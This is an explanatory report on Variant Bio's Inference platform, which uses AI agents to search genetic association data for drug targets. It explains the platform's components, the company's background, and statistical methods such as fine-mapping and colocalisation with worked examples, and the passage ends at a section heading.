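# Variant Bio's Inference: AI agents that search human genetic data for drug targets

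## The January 2026 launch and the background to it

Inference is a software platform on which AI agents search human genetic data for drug targets. A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. An AI agent is a program that plans a task, runs other software, reads the results and decides what to do next. Variant Bio, a biotechnology company in Seattle, launched Inference on 6 January 2026. The company had built the platform for its own scientists and now offered it to research partners in the pharmaceutical industry, who can also load their own genetic data.

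In its press release, Variant Bio (2026) called Inference "the world's first agentic genomic drug discovery platform" and cited seven years of development and more than $100 million of investment. The company was founded in 2018, so the seven years cover nearly its whole history. The investment went into "data and infrastructure", which presumably includes collecting and sequencing DNA around the world as well as writing software.

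The platform predates the January launch, which added the agents and the general offer to partners. *Genomic discovery on the road less traveled*, a June 2025 feature by SoftBank Vision Fund, one of Variant Bio's investors, covers the platform under the name VB-Inference and describes its chat tool for exploring the database. An older product page, Variant Bio's *VB-Inference*, mentions customised language models that reason over thousands of genetic studies. The drug company Novo Nordisk signed a deal involving the platform a year before the launch.

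Whether Inference was the first of its kind depends on how one defines the category. Six days later Open Targets (2026), a consortium that publishes free data on drug targets, released a connector that lets AI agents query its database. This doesn't refute the company's claim, because the connector came second and isn't itself an agent. But it let researchers use their own general-purpose agents to query a large public database of drug targets.

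Press coverage adds little to the company's release, so the articles are best counted with it as a single source. The Reuters story by Sneha S K, which Dawn (2026) printed the next day, reports no test of the platform and quotes no outside scientist. Drug Target Review's *New AI genomics platform targets kidney and cardiorenal disease* (2026) repeats the "world's first" label almost word for word.

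### Targets and drug candidates

Reuters wrote that the platform applies AI to genetic data "to discover new drug candidates to send into human trials", while the company wrote of helping drug makers "discover and validate therapeutic targets". Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer continues kidney disease dealmaking run with $120M Variant Bio pact*, which covers a deal that Variant Bio announced the same day, also describes the platform as finding targets. A drug candidate is a specific compound or biological product that a developer has chosen to test in people, and getting from a target to a candidate usually takes years.

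Drug discovery begins with the search for a target, a molecule that genetic or biochemical evidence ties to a disease. Researchers then validate the target by confirming that it takes part in the disease and that changing its activity would help. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a review of computational drug design, describes the chemistry that follows. Chemists search for "hits", molecules that bind to the target and disturb its function, often by screening large collections of compounds. They modify the hits over many rounds so that they bind more tightly to the target, avoid binding to other proteins and dissolve well enough to use.

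The developer then runs laboratory and animal tests to answer basic questions about safety. The US drug regulator, the FDA, calls this stage preclinical research in *The Drug Development Process*. At some point during development, the developer chooses the single molecule it will test in people. *Trained Immunity*, a review that includes a general roadmap of drug development, marks this choice as a separate milestone.

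Before any trial in people, a US developer must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to review the application. FDA's *Step 3* gives rough numbers for what happens next:

- Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people and looks mainly at dose and side effects. About 70% of drugs go on.
- Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and gathers more safety data, along with early signs of whether the drug works. About 33% go on.
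- Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and tests whether the drug benefits them. Some 25–30% go on.

At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. After phase 3, the regulator reviews all the data and decides whether to approve the drug. *Drug Discovery and Development for Heart Failure Using Multi-Omics Approaches* puts the chance of going from phase 1 to approval at 10%. The whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs around $2.6 billion, according to an estimate in *Trained Immunity*.

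Inference works at the start of this sequence. According to the release, the agents judge whether a gene has a causal role in a disease, work out whether a drug should raise or lower its activity, look for signs that interfering with it would be dangerous, and rank the most likely genes across hundreds of stretches of DNA. All of this is computation on existing data. The release doesn't mention designing molecules.

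"Validate" therefore has a narrower meaning in the release than in the drug-design review. Fuller validation needs experiments, which Variant Bio also does. Its job advert, *(Senior) Research Associate, Discovery Biology*, asks for someone to run tests in cells that connect variants "with target genes, relevant cell types, molecular pathways, and disease phenotypes". Even after such experiments, developers usually can't show that a new drug has an effect in patients until phase 2 trials.

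The Reuters wording has some basis. Variant Bio develops drugs as well as software, and it says that four of its own drug programmes are based on targets from the platform. But by that account, the platform supplied the targets, and the drugs came from later work.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% success rate in phase 1 over the latest three-year window, well above comparable programmes without AI. This is limited evidence for a platform like Inference, which searches for drug targets. The largest group of programmes in the analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that scientists already knew. A smaller group used AI to find the target, and the whole sample was fairly small.

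The advantage also appeared in a phase that reveals little about target choice. A badly chosen target mostly produces a drug that is tolerable but doesn't work, and such a drug tends to fail in phase 2 or 3. According to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a review of genetics in drug discovery, lack of efficacy accounts for about half of drug failures and safety for about a quarter. Roland found that the AI-enabled programmes performed about the same as the rest in phase 2.

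### The company

Variant Bio's *Media & Press* page lists three founders: the geneticists Kaja Wasik and Stephane Castel, who met while studying at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe. It also lists a staff of 40 and total funding of $130 million, the same figures that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in January 2025.

Wolfe's ties to Variant Bio affect how one should read his praise in the release. He calls Inference "one of the most impressive applications of agentic AI" and commends the company for avoiding hype. The release introduces him only as co-founder and managing partner of Lux Capital, an investment firm. According to Variant Bio's *About Us* page, he also sits on the company's board. Lux led the company's first announced funding round, of $16 million.

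Accounts of the founding differ a little. According to SoftBank's feature, Wasik and Castel conceived the company over cocktails in a New York bar. Garfinkle (2024), in *Lux’s Josh Wolfe on launching Lux Labs and making science fiction reality*, also names those two as the founders, "with critical involvement from Lux", but quotes Wolfe as saying "We decided to start a company where none existed". In either account, Wolfe's praise carries the weight of a statement from inside the company.

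Variant Bio originally set out to look for people with unusual health traits. Xconomy's *Variant Emerges With $16M to Find “Outlier Humans” to Reveal New Drugs* covered its public debut during the pandemic, when it had ten staff. Andrew Farnum, the chief executive, said then that larger rivals sequence the DNA of as many people as they can, while Variant Bio would first work out where useful rare variants were likely to be common. It favoured populations that had once shrunk to a small number of people, had adapted to a harsh environment, or often had marriages between relatives.

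If one person in 10,000 carries a certain variant, a study of 3,000 people will probably include no carriers. But on an island where one person in ten carries the same variant, a study of that size will include about 300 carriers, enough to compare with non-carriers. Wolfe gave a real example in Lux Capital's *An Invitation*. A study of 3,000 Samoans contributed to a finding about obesity that, he wrote, would ordinarily have required tens of millions of Europeans. The figure comes from an investor, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The company doesn't apply its rule strictly, since it also works with people in East Africa whose genetic diversity is unusually large.

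Farnum also argues on commercial grounds that companies searching the same few databases keep finding the same targets. New targets are scarce. John Xue, a SoftBank investor on Variant Bio's board, says approved medicines address about 700 targets, while the human genome has about 20,000 genes. *Application of artificial intelligence large language models in drug target discovery* gives a lower count of fewer than 500 validated targets as of 2022.

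Variant Bio has changed what it does with its findings more than once. GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, reported that in 2023 the company, which had more than 20 research partnerships on six continents, turned from identifying variants towards making its own medicines for fibrotic, kidney, liver and other diseases. By 2025 it was also earning money from its platform. Castel told SoftBank that drug discovery was "still our North Star", but that the company was open to letting partners use its software. Wasik has since left to work in wildlife conservation, though Variant Bio's *Our Team* page still lists her among its outside scientists. The platform business has continued to grow. In September 2026, Variant Bio (2026) announced that Boehringer Ingelheim, its partner in kidney disease, had extended their collaboration to cardiovascular disease. The company has promised part of its revenue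 to the communities whose DNA it studies.

### From a variant to a target

A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, or one of the versions found there. At a given position, most people might have the DNA letter C and a few might have T. Most variants matter little, but some matter a good deal. For example, certain variants in a gene called *PCSK9* are associated with low levels of LDL, or "bad", cholesterol, and drug companies used that finding to develop medicines that lower cholesterol by inhibiting PCSK9.

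To find such links, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests many variants for a statistical link with a disease or trait. For example, they might measure cholesterol in 100,000 people and then check, for each of several million variants, whether people with one version have higher cholesterol on average than people with the other.

A GWAS produces a list of loci. A locus is a stretch of the genome that shows a link with the trait, and it often contains several genes. Neighbouring pieces of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, so if one variant affects cholesterol, the variants around it will show a link too, because the same people carry them. GWAS of heart failure, for instance, have repeatedly found loci that researchers label *ABO*, *PSRC1*, *LPA* and *BAG3*. These are gene names, but such labels are often used for convenience and don't prove that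 the named gene is responsible.

The causal gene is the one through which the variant affects the disease. At one locus for cholesterol it is *HMGCR*, which carries the instructions for the enzyme that statins block. According to the review of genetics in drug discovery, GWAS confirmed this target only after statins had already succeeded. It's much easier to pick the right gene at a locus when a successful drug already acts on that gene.

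Without that hindsight, a GWAS result leaves many questions unanswered. At a locus with three genes, A, B and C, the strongest signal might fall between A and B. If the variant there doesn't change either gene's protein, it may instead alter a switch that controls how much protein cells make from C, further along. The GWAS alone wouldn't reveal this. Even if researchers knew that C was the causal gene, they would still have to find out whether a drug should block its protein or boost it, since the wrong choice could make patients worse. They would also need to know what else the protein does in the body and whether a drug could reach it. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* notes that researchers haven't settled how best to get from GWAS results to targets.

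Multi-omic data can narrow the choice. They combine several types of molecular measurement from the same people, such as gene activity, proteins and metabolites (small molecules that the body's chemistry uses and produces). In the imaginary case, blood samples might show that people with the variant have half the usual amount of protein C but normal amounts of A and B. That would make C the stronger candidate, but it wouldn't be proof, because blood may not reflect what happens in the kidney or liver.

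Checking one locus this way means consulting many separate datasets, and a common disease can have hundreds of loci. Variant Bio wants its agents to do this work. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from text and can write, reason and issue commands to software. An LLM on its own, asked which gene at a locus causes kidney disease, answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. An agent given the same question could look up the locus in a GWAS database, find three genes, request protein data for each, find that only C differs, and then search for other diseases linked to C that might warn of side effects.

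The company says its agents chain together hundreds of such queries, and it contrasts them with AI systems that review published literature. It calls the agents autonomous, and Reuters wrote of "minimal human intervention". Neither gives a figure for how often a scientist has to correct them.

### Evidence that bears on the platform

A direct test of Inference would be fairly simple to describe. One would give the agents loci whose causal genes scientists have established by experiment, make sure that the underlying LLM couldn't just recall the answers, and count how often the agents chose correctly, next to human geneticists with the same data. Nobody appears to have published such a test. That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence:

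- The company's own descriptions set out what the platform contains and what the agents should do, but they can't establish how often the agents are right.
- Outside scientists have studied the statistical methods for moving from a locus to a causal gene. An agent that relies on those methods inherits their errors, however well it reasons.
- Published studies of the populations that Variant Bio works with can show whether its choice of populations leads to new genetic findings.
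- The history of drugs whose targets had human genetic evidence behind them indicates how much a target of this sort improves a drug's chances.
- Researchers have tested other AI agents on biomedical analysis. Their scores give some idea of what to expect from Inference, with the caveat that the agents and the data differ.
- Deals show what drug companies will pay for access, often before they know whether it works. The company's own drug programmes could eventually say more, if a drug against one of the platform's targets helps patients in a trial.

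## What the company says is inside the platform

Variant Bio has described five parts of Inference: a store of genetic results, a programming interface for querying it, two machine-learning tools named VB-Predict and VB-Atlas, and the agents. Nearly everything public about them comes from the launch release by Variant Bio (2026) and older pages on the company's website. The company doesn't appear to have published a technical paper on any of them. Standard methods exist for what each part does, and they give a fair idea of how the parts probably work, though Variant Bio's versions may differ.

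According to SoftBank Vision Fund, Stephane Castel built the platform. He was a lead analyst on GTEx, a large study of how variants alter gene activity, and he co-founded Fiix, a software company that Rockwell Automation bought in 2020. His public remarks on the platform are brief and cover its purpose more than how it works.

### The data store

The store holds results from GWAS. Each result, or association, records how one variant relates to one trait: the estimated effect, the uncertainty around it, and how easily chance alone could have produced it. Variant Bio says the platform has processed hundreds of billions of associations from tens of thousands of studies. Those figures are consistent with each other, since a modern GWAS often covers around ten million variants, and 20,000 studies of that size would yield 200 billion associations.

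Some of the data come from published studies and from biobanks, which are large collections of DNA and health records. The rest come from the company's own studies, in which researchers sequence participants' whole genomes and measure their traits and molecules in depth, according to Variant Bio's *Our Work*. The company hasn't said how much of the store is its own. The number of studies doesn't show this, because measuring 3,000 proteins in a single cohort can produce 3,000 GWAS. The company also calls the store the largest of its kind but gives no comparison.

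Research groups report their results in different ways, so somebody has to convert them to a common form before anyone can compare them. This is called harmonising, and it involves at least four things:

- Genome build. Each variant has a position on a reference genome, and scientists have released several versions, or builds, of that reference. A variant at position 5,000,000 in one build might be at 5,060,000 in the next. A program that mixes the two will look up the wrong piece of DNA.
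- Counted allele. An allele is one of the versions of a variant. One study may count copies of T and report that each copy raises a trait by 0.2 units. Another may count copies of C and report that each copy lowers it by 0.2. These are the same finding. Variants with the versions A and T are harder to match, because A on one strand of DNA always pairs with T on the other. If two studies read opposite strands, their letters swap, and analysts have to work out which is which from how common each version is.
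- Units. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, and the second number is about 88 times the first.
- Trait names. "CKD", "chronic kidney disease" and "chronic renal failure" may all refer to one condition. Related traits can also run in opposite directions: high creatinine is a bad sign, while a high filtration rate is usually a good one.

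A mistake about which allele was counted is especially harmful because it reverses a gene's apparent effect. Researchers could end up blocking a protein that patients need more of. Variant Bio hasn't described how it checks for such mistakes.

There is some evidence that a well-prepared data source makes agents more reliable. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test of how well six AI systems could retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Luebbert's team wrote 120 queries and worked out the right answers by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. One model received the same request for Ebola sequences three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 of the 266 it should have found. The agents often stopped partway through long lists of results or applied filters incorrectly. When the team gave them a fixed retrieval program to call, every agent scored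 above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%.

Anthropic, which makes some of the models in the test, published the article. The result supports Variant Bio's choice to structure its data before giving agents access to it. But the test measured only whether agents fetched the right records, so it provides little evidence of how well they interpret human genetics.

### The programming interface

An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. An agent might request every strong association near a certain gene and get back a table. Variant Bio says its API can search "hundreds of millions of data points in seconds". That is roughly a thousandth of the number of associations the platform has processed, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It may keep one summary for each gene in each study, which would make 400 million entries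 for 20,000 genes and 20,000 studies, but this is a guess.

The company contrasts its approach with "static, precomputed results", where an analysis is run once and the answers are stored. Users can look these up quickly, but only for questions the builders foresaw. With live queries, a drug company could upload its own GWAS and include it in a fresh analysis. But the same question may get a different answer after Variant Bio adds new data. Keeping dated copies of the data store would solve this, but the company hasn't said whether it does so.

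Variant Bio's *Software Engineer*, an undated job advert from before the launch, describes a data platform that runs entirely on Amazon's cloud and that scientists query through internal APIs. API Evangelist's *Variant Bio*, an entry in an independent index of APIs, listed no public API in July 2026. An academic group that wanted to test Inference would therefore need the company's cooperation.

### VB-Predict

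VB-Predict uses neural networks to predict people's traits from molecules in their bodies. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the model's outputs match known examples. Here, the examples would be people for whom the company has both a trait, such as kidney function, and measurements of RNA, proteins and metabolites.

Once trained, such a model can fill gaps in other studies. Suppose one study has liver scans and blood proteins for 2,000 people, and another has only blood proteins for 10,000. A model that learns to estimate liver fat from the proteins in the first group can do the same in the second. Researchers could then run a GWAS of liver fat on all 12,000 people, although estimates are noisier than scans. Variant Bio's pre-launch page *Genomic Discovery* promotes this as a way to study more diseases with the same cohorts.

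The page also describes the predictions as accurate, without giving a figure. Even a model that is accurate in its original cohort can do worse in a new group because the people differ in diet or ancestry, or because the laboratory used a different machine. This is a concern for Variant Bio because it works in places as different as the Faroe Islands and Madagascar.

Variant Bio says the models can also identify the targets "most correlated with disease outcomes". Correlation is a poor guide to choosing drug targets. For example, healthy kidneys clear a small protein called cystatin C from the blood. The protein builds up when the kidneys fail, so a model would probably rank it among the best predictors of kidney disease. But removing it wouldn't repair the kidneys. Genetic evidence can help because a disease doesn't change the DNA a person inherited. VB-Predict's output is therefore more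 useful as one input among several than as a list of targets.

VB-Predict predicts traits from molecules, but its name could be confused with a more common type of model, which predicts the levels of molecules from people's DNA. *OmicsPred as a centralised resource for genetic prediction of multi-omic traits*, a 2026 preprint, presents a public collection of such models.

### VB-Atlas

VB-Atlas represents genes by embeddings that it learns from tens of thousands of association studies. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items have similar lists. Variant Bio hasn't published its method, but a common way to make embeddings starts with a table like this one, which has invented scores for how strongly three genes are associated with four traits:

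| Gene | Kidney disease | Protein in urine | LDL cholesterol | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The two kidney columns rise and fall together, and so do the other two. Averaging each pair therefore shortens each row to two numbers and loses little information. Gene A becomes (5.5, 0.5), gene B becomes (2.5, 1) and gene C becomes (0.5, 5.5). These shortened rows are called embeddings. With 20,000 genes and thousands of traits, nobody could pick the groups by eye, so an algorithm finds the combinations of columns that preserve most of the information, keeping perhaps a few hundred numbers per gene.

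Cosine similarity is a standard way to compare two embeddings. One multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

- A and B: (5.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (5.52 × 2.69) = 0.96
- A and C: (5.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5.5) ÷ (5.52 × 5.52) = 0.18

A score of 1 means two genes have the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns have nothing in common. Genes A and B score 0.96 even though B's associations are about half as strong, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. If A is a well-known kidney gene, B might be worth investigating.

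Traits can have embeddings too. If kidney disease has the embedding (1, 0), multiplying its entries by the matching entries of each gene's embedding and adding the results gives 5.5 for gene A (close to the 6 in the table), 2.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Ranking genes by this number shows which are most strongly associated with kidney disease. Variant Bio lists both this kind of search and the search for genes with similar profiles. It also says that VB-Atlas makes the data accessible to LLMs. An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a table with hundreds of millions of entries is too long for it, but a list of the top 20 genes fits easily.

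Weaknesses in the table carry over to the embeddings. If the table assigns each association to every gene at a locus, neighbouring genes will get nearly identical embeddings even when only one is causal. A gene with weak, noisy scores can also end up with an embedding similar to a well-established gene's by chance. Variant Bio hasn't stated how it assigns associations to genes or whether it has tested the map against known drug targets.

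VB-Atlas is unrelated to AlphaGenome Atlas, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in September. AlphaGenome Atlas contains precomputed predictions of the molecular effects of DNA variants.

### The agents and the Model Context Protocol

The Inference Agents sit on top of the other four parts. They connect to other software partly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications call outside tools and data sources. A typical exchange goes like this:

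1. A scientist opens an AI application, such as the desktop version of Claude or ChatGPT. The application connects to an MCP server, a program that stands in front of a data source.
2. The server sends the application a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the inputs that the tool needs.
3. The scientist types a question. The application passes it to the LLM together with the list of tools.
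4. The LLM writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs, such as a gene and a disease.
5. The application sends the call to the server. The server runs the query and returns the result.
6. The LLM reads the result, then either answers the question or makes another call.

OpenCRAVAT, a tool for interpreting genetic variants, has a public version of this. Its MCP tools can annotate a variant or convert a change in a protein to a position in the genome. The figures they return, such as how common a variant is, come from the software, not the LLM's memory. OpenCRAVAT's chat service uses a Claude model by default, but users can switch to another.

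MCP standardises the connection but does not check the LLM's reasoning. An LLM can still choose the wrong tool, misread a correct table or answer from memory without calling a tool. The choice of LLM therefore matters, and with MCP it may depend on which application the partner uses. This seems to be a change, since Variant Bio wrote on its older product page that it ran all its models on infrastructure it controlled, which also matters for privacy.

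### Tracing an invented request

Castel told SoftBank Vision Fund that the platform lets scientists ask whether a given gene is "driving the disease". For example, a scientist might ask, "Is gene X a plausible target for kidney disease?" The results in the following illustration are invented, and Variant Bio hasn't published a record of a real request.

The LLM first breaks the question into parts: whether X affects the kidneys, in which direction, and what else it does. It then calls the API for kidney associations near X. The API returns a variant. In three separate studies, people with the letter T at that variant have slightly worse kidney filtration.

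This variant might act through X or through a neighbouring gene, Y. The agent requests protein data and finds that people with T have 20% more of protein X. It then runs a colocalisation test, which estimates whether the same variant causes both the protein and kidney changes. The test gives strong support for X and weak support for Y. Since higher levels of protein X are associated with worse kidney health, a drug should lower them.

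The agent then queries VB-Atlas, which returns several known kidney genes with profiles like X's. VB-Predict ranks protein X among the molecules that help predict kidney decline. Both results fit, but neither adds much evidence. VB-Atlas may draw on the same three studies, and protein X could be either a consequence of kidney damage or a cause.

Finally, the agent searches for other traits in people who naturally have less of protein X and finds that they have low counts of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The agent reports that X is a plausible target, that a drug should lower it, and that bleeding is a possible side effect. A scientist would then have to test this in kidney cells.

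An early mistake could make this answer wrong without being visible in the report. If someone had entered the wrong allele for the kidney studies, the agent would recommend raising protein X, and the report would read just as well. Mistakes are more likely in longer analyses. If an analysis took 200 calls and each had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 were right would be about 13%. The chance of a correct conclusion would be higher, because many errors don't affect the conclusion and an agent may notice some of them, but the risk is still a reason for a scientist to inspect the steps.

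Some other systems include ways to check their work. According to IGVF's */chat*, a help page for a public genetics catalogue, the catalogue's chat tool shows the exact query behind each answer and reminds users to check anything critical. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a team of AI agents for drug research, one of which reviews the others' methods and claims. The system's code is public. Inference may have similar features, but Variant Bio didn't mention any in its release.

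The company wrote that its agents work from "first principles", unlike systems that review literature. That may well be true of the data queries, but the LLM's training text probably includes many papers on well-known genes, which could bias it towards them. If an agent ranked a well-known kidney gene first, the ranking might come from the data or from those papers. One could check by hiding the gene names and seeing whether the ranking changed.

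### What was new in January 2026

The older pages on VB-Inference carry no dates, but they and SoftBank's June 2025 feature allow a rough comparison with the release:

| Part | Before the launch | January 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Data store | Public data, harmonised and searchable alongside the company's own | The same, with a stated size |
| Interface | An interactive data application and internal APIs | One API behind the whole platform; partners can upload data |
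| Trait prediction | Unnamed models that predict traits from multi-omic data | VB-Predict |
| Map of genes and traits | Customised LLMs that combine results across thousands of studies | VB-Atlas, with embeddings from tens of thousands of studies |
| AI tools | Inference Chat, for exploring the database | Agents that chain hundreds of queries, with MCP connections |

The agents and the MCP connections look like the main additions. VB-Predict seems to be a new name for models the company already had. It is less clear whether VB-Atlas is new, because the older pages describe a similar purpose but don't mention embeddings.

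Variant Bio has softened its claim about causation. On its older page, the company wrote that the platform "establishes causation not correlation" by anchoring its analyses on the genome. In the release, it wrote of ranking "putative causal genes", which is closer to what such methods can deliver. The older page also advertised finding new uses for existing drugs, which the release omits.

The name "Inference" can mislead, because Variant Bio's *Collaborations* applies it to partnerships that the company announced in April 2024 and January 2025, well before it introduced the agents. Those deals are evidence of interest in the data and the earlier analysis tools, but they don't show that a drug company had tried the agents and liked them.

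### What the company hasn't disclosed

Neither the release nor the company's product pages contain the following:

- Which LLMs the agents use. Variant Bio named Claude and ChatGPT as applications that can connect to the platform, which doesn't establish that either runs its agents. The job advert lists experience with Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as "nice to have", but Bedrock offers models from many developers.
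- Error rates, whether for the agents, VB-Predict or VB-Atlas. This is the most serious omission. A company might hide its model choices from competitors, but good accuracy figures would help it to sell the platform.
- The degree of human review. The "minimal human intervention" of the Reuters story in Dawn could mean that a scientist approves each plan or only reads the final report.
- The price. Variant Bio puts the combined value of its discovery alliances at more than $200 million, but that total covers whole research partnerships, so one can't work out a fee for the software from it.
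- The number of users. The company refers to "multiple pharmaceutical partners" and doesn't say how many of their scientists use the agents, or how often.

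## How statistics turn a genetic association into a drug target

Variant Bio's older product page mentions colocalisation, but the company hasn't named the other statistical tests its agents use to find causal genes, work out the direction of an effect and look for safety problems. Geneticists have standard methods for all these tasks, and an agent can call them like any other software. *Colocalization Tools*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, lists one of them in a catalogue of callable tools. *GWAS pipeline 2*, a public tutorial from OmicVerse, runs several in a row on real blood-cell data. All these methods rest on assumptions that sometimes fail.

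### From a locus to a few variants

A GWAS usually links many neighbouring variants to a disease at once, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. When the body makes an egg or sperm, the two copies swap a few long stretches, and the child receives the mixture. A swap rarely separates two variants that sit close together, so the same versions stay together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD).

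Suppose the letter T at one variant raises the risk of kidney disease, and 95% of people with that T also have a harmless G at a second variant nearby. In a small study, the G might even be more strongly linked to the disease than the T, just by chance.

Fine-mapping estimates how likely each variant is to be the causal one, often using Bayes factors. A variant's Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the variant affects the trait than if it doesn't. For example, three variants might have Bayes factors of 1,000, 10 and 1 for a disease. If exactly one is causal, and all three were equally likely beforehand, each variant's probability of being causal is its Bayes factor divided by the total of 1,011, which gives 98.9%, 1.0% and 0.1%.

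Strong LD makes the result less clear. With Bayes factors of 1,000, 900 and 1, the top two variants get probabilities of 53% and 47%. Researchers would keep both in a "credible set", the smallest group of variants whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. A larger study would separate the two only if enough people carried one without the other.

Knowing what a piece of DNA does can help break such ties. The PolyFun method gives variants a higher starting probability if they lie in stretches of DNA that cells seem to use. *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis* (Pullin and Wallace, 2025) reports that this raised the number of confident matches between a variant and a trait by 32% across 49 traits.

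Some loci contain several causal variants. Methods that allow for this usually require the LD pattern of the study population, and LD data that don't match that population can produce nonsensical results. Zuber, Grinberg and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Combining evidence from Mendelian randomization and colocalization*, where they analyzed protein data from 35,559 Icelanders. They couldn't find public data on Icelandic LD, so they used British data. The software reported nine causal variants for PCSK9 levels, including some that had almost no association with those levels on their own. The team called this result implausible.

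Variant Bio works with populations whose LD may differ more from the British pattern than Iceland's does. It sequences its own participants, so it can calculate their LD directly. The risk from mismatched LD is greater when an agent combines those results with public studies that report only a summary for each variant. Founder populations, which descend from a small group of people, tend to share longer stretches of DNA, which makes neighbouring variants harder to tell apart. These stretches tend to be shorter in East Africa, where the company also works.

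### From a variant to a gene

Pullin and Wallace note that more than 90% of the variants found in GWAS lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. Many of them probably act by changing how much RNA or protein a cell makes from a nearby gene. To find such effects, researchers look for quantitative trait loci (QTLs), variants linked to the amount of a molecule. An expression QTL (eQTL) is linked to the amount of a gene's RNA, the working copy that cells make from the gene, and a protein QTL (pQTL) is linked to the amount of a protein.

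To find QTLs, researchers run a GWAS with the molecule's level as the trait. They might measure one gene's RNA in 1,000 liver samples and find an average of 10 units in people with two Cs at a variant, 9 in people with a C and a T, and 8 in people with two Ts. Each T is then associated with one unit less RNA.

Most eQTL studies include only a few hundred people and miss many eQTLs. Rosen, Broadaway and colleagues (2025), in *Higher eQTL power reveals signals that boost GWAS colocalization*, estimated that a study of 500 people detects from under 0.1% to 60% of eQTLs, depending on how strong the effects are. The choice of tissue also matters, and few people give kidney samples for research.

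Researchers also make the opposite mistake. eQTLs are so common that one will often lie near a disease variant by chance. If an agent looks up a locus in 50 tissues and reports every gene with an eQTL there, it may return a long list of genes, most of them unrelated to the disease.

### Colocalisation

Colocalisation estimates whether two traits share a causal variant at a locus or merely have causal variants close together. Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies*, introduced the most widely used version, a program called coloc. It compares five hypotheses. For a disease and a protein, these are:

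- H0: no variant at the locus affects either the disease or the protein.
- H1: a variant affects the disease only.
- H2: a variant affects the protein only.
- H3: one variant affects the disease and a different one affects the protein.
- H4: a single variant affects both.

The basic version assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant at the locus. It also needs three starting probabilities, or priors, for any given variant: p1 that it affects only the disease, p2 that it affects only the protein, and p12 that it affects both. Call a variant's Bayes factor A for the disease and B for the protein, and let Σ mean the sum over all variants at the locus. The hypotheses then have these weights:

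| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| H0 | 1 |
| H1 | p1 × ΣA |
| H2 | p2 × ΣB |
| H3 | p1 × p2 × (ΣA × ΣB − ΣAB) |
| H4 | p12 × ΣAB |

The probability of each hypothesis is its weight divided by the sum of all five. The bracket for H4 is the sum of A times B over all variants, so H4's weight is large when the same variant has a high Bayes factor for both traits. The bracket for H3 multiplies A for one variant by B for another and sums over every pair of different variants.

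In an example where p1 and p2 are 0.0001 and p12 is 0.00001, three variants have Bayes factors of 1,000, 10 and 1 for the disease and 800, 5 and 1 for the protein. The products are 800,000, 50 and 1, so the weight of H4 is 0.00001 × 800,051 = 8.0. The five weights add up to 9.18, and the probability of a shared variant is 8.0 ÷ 9.18, or about 0.87.

Now swap the protein's first two Bayes factors, so that they read 5, 800 and 1. The strongest variant for the disease is no longer the strongest for the protein. The products shrink to 5,000, 8,000 and 1, and the probability of a shared variant falls to about 0.10. The last column of this table adds a case with much stronger data, where the Bayes factors are 1,000,000, 10 and 1 for the disease and 10, 1,000,000 and 1 for the protein:

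| Hypothesis | Same top variant | Different top variants | Different top variants, strong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.109 | 0.758 | 0.000 |
| H1 | 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| H2 | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| H3 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.961 |
| H4 | 0.871 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

In the middle column, most of the probability goes to H0, which means that the data are too weak to establish that either trait has a causal variant in the region. The 10% chance of a shared variant (H4) is therefore not evidence that the disease and the protein have separate causes, a hypothesis (H3) that gets less than 1%. Only the last column gives good evidence for separate variants. An agent that reads only the figure for H4 would treat the two cases alike and might discard a good target for lack of data.

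Small cohorts make weak data more likely. In simulations by Giambartolomei and colleagues, a study of 2,000 people gave reliable evidence of colocalisation only when the variant explained close to 2% of the variation in a trait. To do this, a variant with a frequency of 10% would have to shift the trait by about a third of a standard deviation per copy. (About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) At a frequency of 0.1%, the shift would have to exceed three standard deviations, which is very unusual. This supports Variant Bio's plan of looking for populations in which useful variants that are rare elsewhere have become common.

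### How far to trust the result

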